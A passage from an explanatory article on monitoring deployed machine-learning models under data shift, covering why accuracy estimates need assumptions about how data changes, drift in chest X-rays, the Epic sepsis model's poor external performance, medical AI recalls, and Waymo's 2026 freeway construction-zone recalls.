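In their experiments, the estimates were typically two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method works if confidence falls roughly in step with accuracy, so it fails on gaps where the model is confidently wrong, as when a classifier labels a frog as a cat with 95% confidence.

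Another method assumes that only the mix of cases has changed. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 5% of those who do not. If a share π of patients have the disease, the classifier flags this share of all patients:

0.80π + 0.05(1 − π)

When 4% of patients have the disease, the classifier flags 8% of all patients. If it starts flagging 20%, the formula gives a new disease rate of 20%. The classifier's error rate then rises from 5.6% to 8%, because it still misses a fifth of sick patients and there are now more of them.

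However, the same figures could also arise if the disease rate were still 4% but a change among healthy patients had raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 17.5%. The classifier would also flag 20% of patients in this case, but its error rate would be 17.6%.

Two hospitals could have identical sets of scans, with the first explanation true at one and the second true at the other. Any method that uses only the scans and the classifier's outputs must give both hospitals the same estimate. Their true error rates differ by 9.6 percentage points, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 4.8 points at one of them. Neither more unlabelled scans nor a better formula would lower that minimum.

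This is why no method can estimate accuracy under every possible shift. Garg and colleagues prove a more formal version of this claim, that any such estimate must assume something about how the data can change. The alarm that Schirmer and colleagues built for models that adapt during use also depends on such an assumption. Checking it requires at least some correctly labeled data from service.

### Drift in chest X-rays

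In medical imaging, data drift and model performance can diverge widely. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used more than 200,000 chest X-rays to study a natural shift, the arrival of COVID-19. They also created artificial shifts by changing the mix of patients. They compared three detectors: one looked for changes in a compressed description of each image, one looked for changes in a classifier's outputs, and one combined the two.

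The classifier's measured performance barely changed when COVID-19 appeared, but drift detectors that used its outputs picked up the new disease. An operator who tracked only performance could have missed the new kind of patient. However, an alarm from the drift detectors would not have meant that the classifier was getting worse at the findings it was trained to label.

Detection also depended heavily on the number of images and on which patient features had changed. To see why the number of images matters, suppose a classifier reports cloudy lungs in 20% of ordinary X-rays and 80% of those from patients with a new disease. If the new disease accounts for 2% of X-rays, the share reported as cloudy rises from 20% to 21.2%. Chance alone typically moves that share by about 1.3 points in a sample of 1,000 X-rays, which is enough to hide the rise, but by only about 0.3 points in a sample of 20,000.

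An earlier study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), found that a detectable difference between hospitals did not always mean worse performance. It used 158,323 X-rays from three US hospital systems. Networks could identify which system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, so a drift alarm between hospitals would almost always have gone off. But pneumonia detection was significantly worse at outside hospitals in only three of five comparisons. In one of those three, a model trained on two systems had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those systems and 0.815 at the third.

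### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

An outside study revealed the best-known failure of a deployed clinical model. Epic, a US maker of hospital record software, sold a model that scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed the model using data from about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although researchers had published little independent evidence of how well it worked.

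Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the sepsis prediction model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They used 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. They excluded stays in which staff could see the model's alerts.

| Measure | Result |
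|---|---|
| AUROC in Epic's own documents | 0.76–0.83 |
| AUROC at Michigan | 0.63 |
| Stays with an alert | 18% |
| Sepsis cases with an alert | 33% |
| Alerts that were correct | 12% |

The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. This was still better than chance, since an alarm that went off at random in 18% of hospital stays would have caught only about 18% of cases. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already treated promptly with antibiotics.

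Wong and colleagues measured the failure but did not establish its cause. The patients at Michigan may have differed from those in Epic's data, but the definition of sepsis also differed. They criticised Epic's reliance on billing codes, which may record when doctors treated sepsis rather than when it began. A model trained on these codes can learn to recognise when doctors suspect sepsis.

Later evidence supports that explanation. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) studied about 77,000 hospital stays at Michigan. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when scores from the whole stay were counted. This fell to 62% with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. A monitor that compared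 each patient's highest score with the final diagnosis would have reported the inflated 87%.

Wong and colleagues also counted the model's daily alerts at 24 US hospitals in early 2020, as the pandemic began. Alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had about a third fewer patients, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Some of these alerts may have been correct, because the remaining patients were sicker. Michigan turned the alerts off in April 2020. Counting alerts requires no diagnoses, so it can reveal a shift like the one the pandemic caused within weeks.

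Repairing the model took much longer. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled it, changed its definition of sepsis and begun recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before use. That was 16 months after the Michigan study appeared and almost four years after the first hospital stays it covered.

Recalls are a broader but cruder measure. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), by Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Companies do discover problems in service, then, often early, but the recall figures don't show how many problems remain in the other 890 devices, because hospitals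 may not have looked for them. Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier review that found little evidence or practical guidance on monitoring the performance of medical AI.

### Waymo's construction zones

Waymo owns its cars, can review their recordings, and can change the software on all of them within days, advantages that a hospital software supplier lacks. Its 2026 record with freeway construction zones is therefore a useful test of how well an operator can find and repair gaps when it controls the whole fleet.

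NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's account of the first events. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describe the filing for the later events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car enters a construction zone on a Phoenix freeway |
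| 19 April | Five more cars do so in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has added safeguards |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo meets to review the events and restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 June | Waymo begins a software update |
| 25 June | Freeway service begins to resume |
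| 1 October to 6 November | Cars are involved in eight closed-lane incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 vehicles |

In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp-closure signs. The work had been planned in advance, so Waymo responded partly by improving the cars' information about closures. In the Bay Area, the cars drove between cones marking off a lane. The June update was meant to help cars recognise construction zones, give those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when they detect that they might be inside one. Slowing down is a fallback that works only if the car detects the zone.

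A training-data gap may have contributed to these events, but Waymo has not established that it did. According to the June filing, the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Too few training examples of closed ramps could explain a failure to recognise one, but so could an outdated map. If a car recognised the cones but drove between them to avoid something else, its priorities were wrong, which could be due to its training or to a rule that an engineer wrote. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank in both the original filing of 17 June and the amended version of 2 July.

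All 13 entries in the spring happened on three days, and cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the entries are closer to a few independent failures than to 13. The filing does not give the number of freeway miles or the number of closures that cars handled correctly, so nobody can calculate from it whether the failure rate fell after June. Comparing the vehicle totals does not show this either, because the June recall covered 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall also included its sixth.

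### Two readings of the record

Supporters of fleet monitoring can point to Waymo's response to the Bay Area events. The company reviewed them and restricted its freeway service within a day, then sent an update to every driverless car within six weeks. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events behind the November recall. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, and no one can quickly correct that mistake in all of them.

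A sceptic could argue that Waymo declared a remedy and the failures continued. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman had already made a similar argument after the June recall. He objects that Waymo took no apparent action after the first Phoenix event until five more had occurred, and that the safeguards it then added did not prevent the events in May. He thinks temporary limits on where cars may drive are hard to get right because an operator cannot track every hazard in real time. He also asks whether a move towards networks that handle the whole driving task has made faults harder to fix, but offers no evidence that it has.

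Koopman's other two examples are flooded roads and school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the flooding case. On 20 April, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The car had detected the hazard, so a monitor for unfamiliar inputs would have added little. Waymo restricted driving that same day when and where flooding was more likely, and recalled 3,791 vehicles while it worked on a permanent fix.

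The school-bus case is a closer parallel. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had updated the software on all the affected cars by the time it filed the report in December 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed, and Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations came after it. The update may still have helped, since the fleet has grown and people may now be watching for violations. At least one later case, in Austin, involved a wrong answer from a remote worker.

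Both readings of the freeway record fit the facts, but one concerns the restrictions and the other the repairs. Waymo's restrictions removed the hazard quickly wherever they kept cars off freeways entirely. The repairs are less convincing, because each return to service relied on a judgement that the new software was good enough, and testing that judgement takes many encounters with closures. If cars wrongly entered one closure in 500, showing that an update had cut this to one in 5,000 would take about 15,000 closures without a failure, by the rule of three. Simulation can supply many of these closures, but only with layouts that its designers include.

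It is also uncertain how much Waymo's own monitoring contributed to these discoveries. The filings record when its safety committee met, but not how it learned of each event. Koopman notes that a video of one of the May events had been widely shared, and that all three recalls followed prominent news stories. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that in November a driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Errors that occur in public, in front of cameras, are much easier to discover than a wrong drug dose or an unfair loan decision.

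California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had kept entering active construction zones despite the company's corrective measures. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California over safety.

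On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo still had no final remedy for the closed-lane problem and was keeping its robotaxis off freeways in the meantime. The company plans to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car. According to Paoletto, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions before it can resume driverless service in California.
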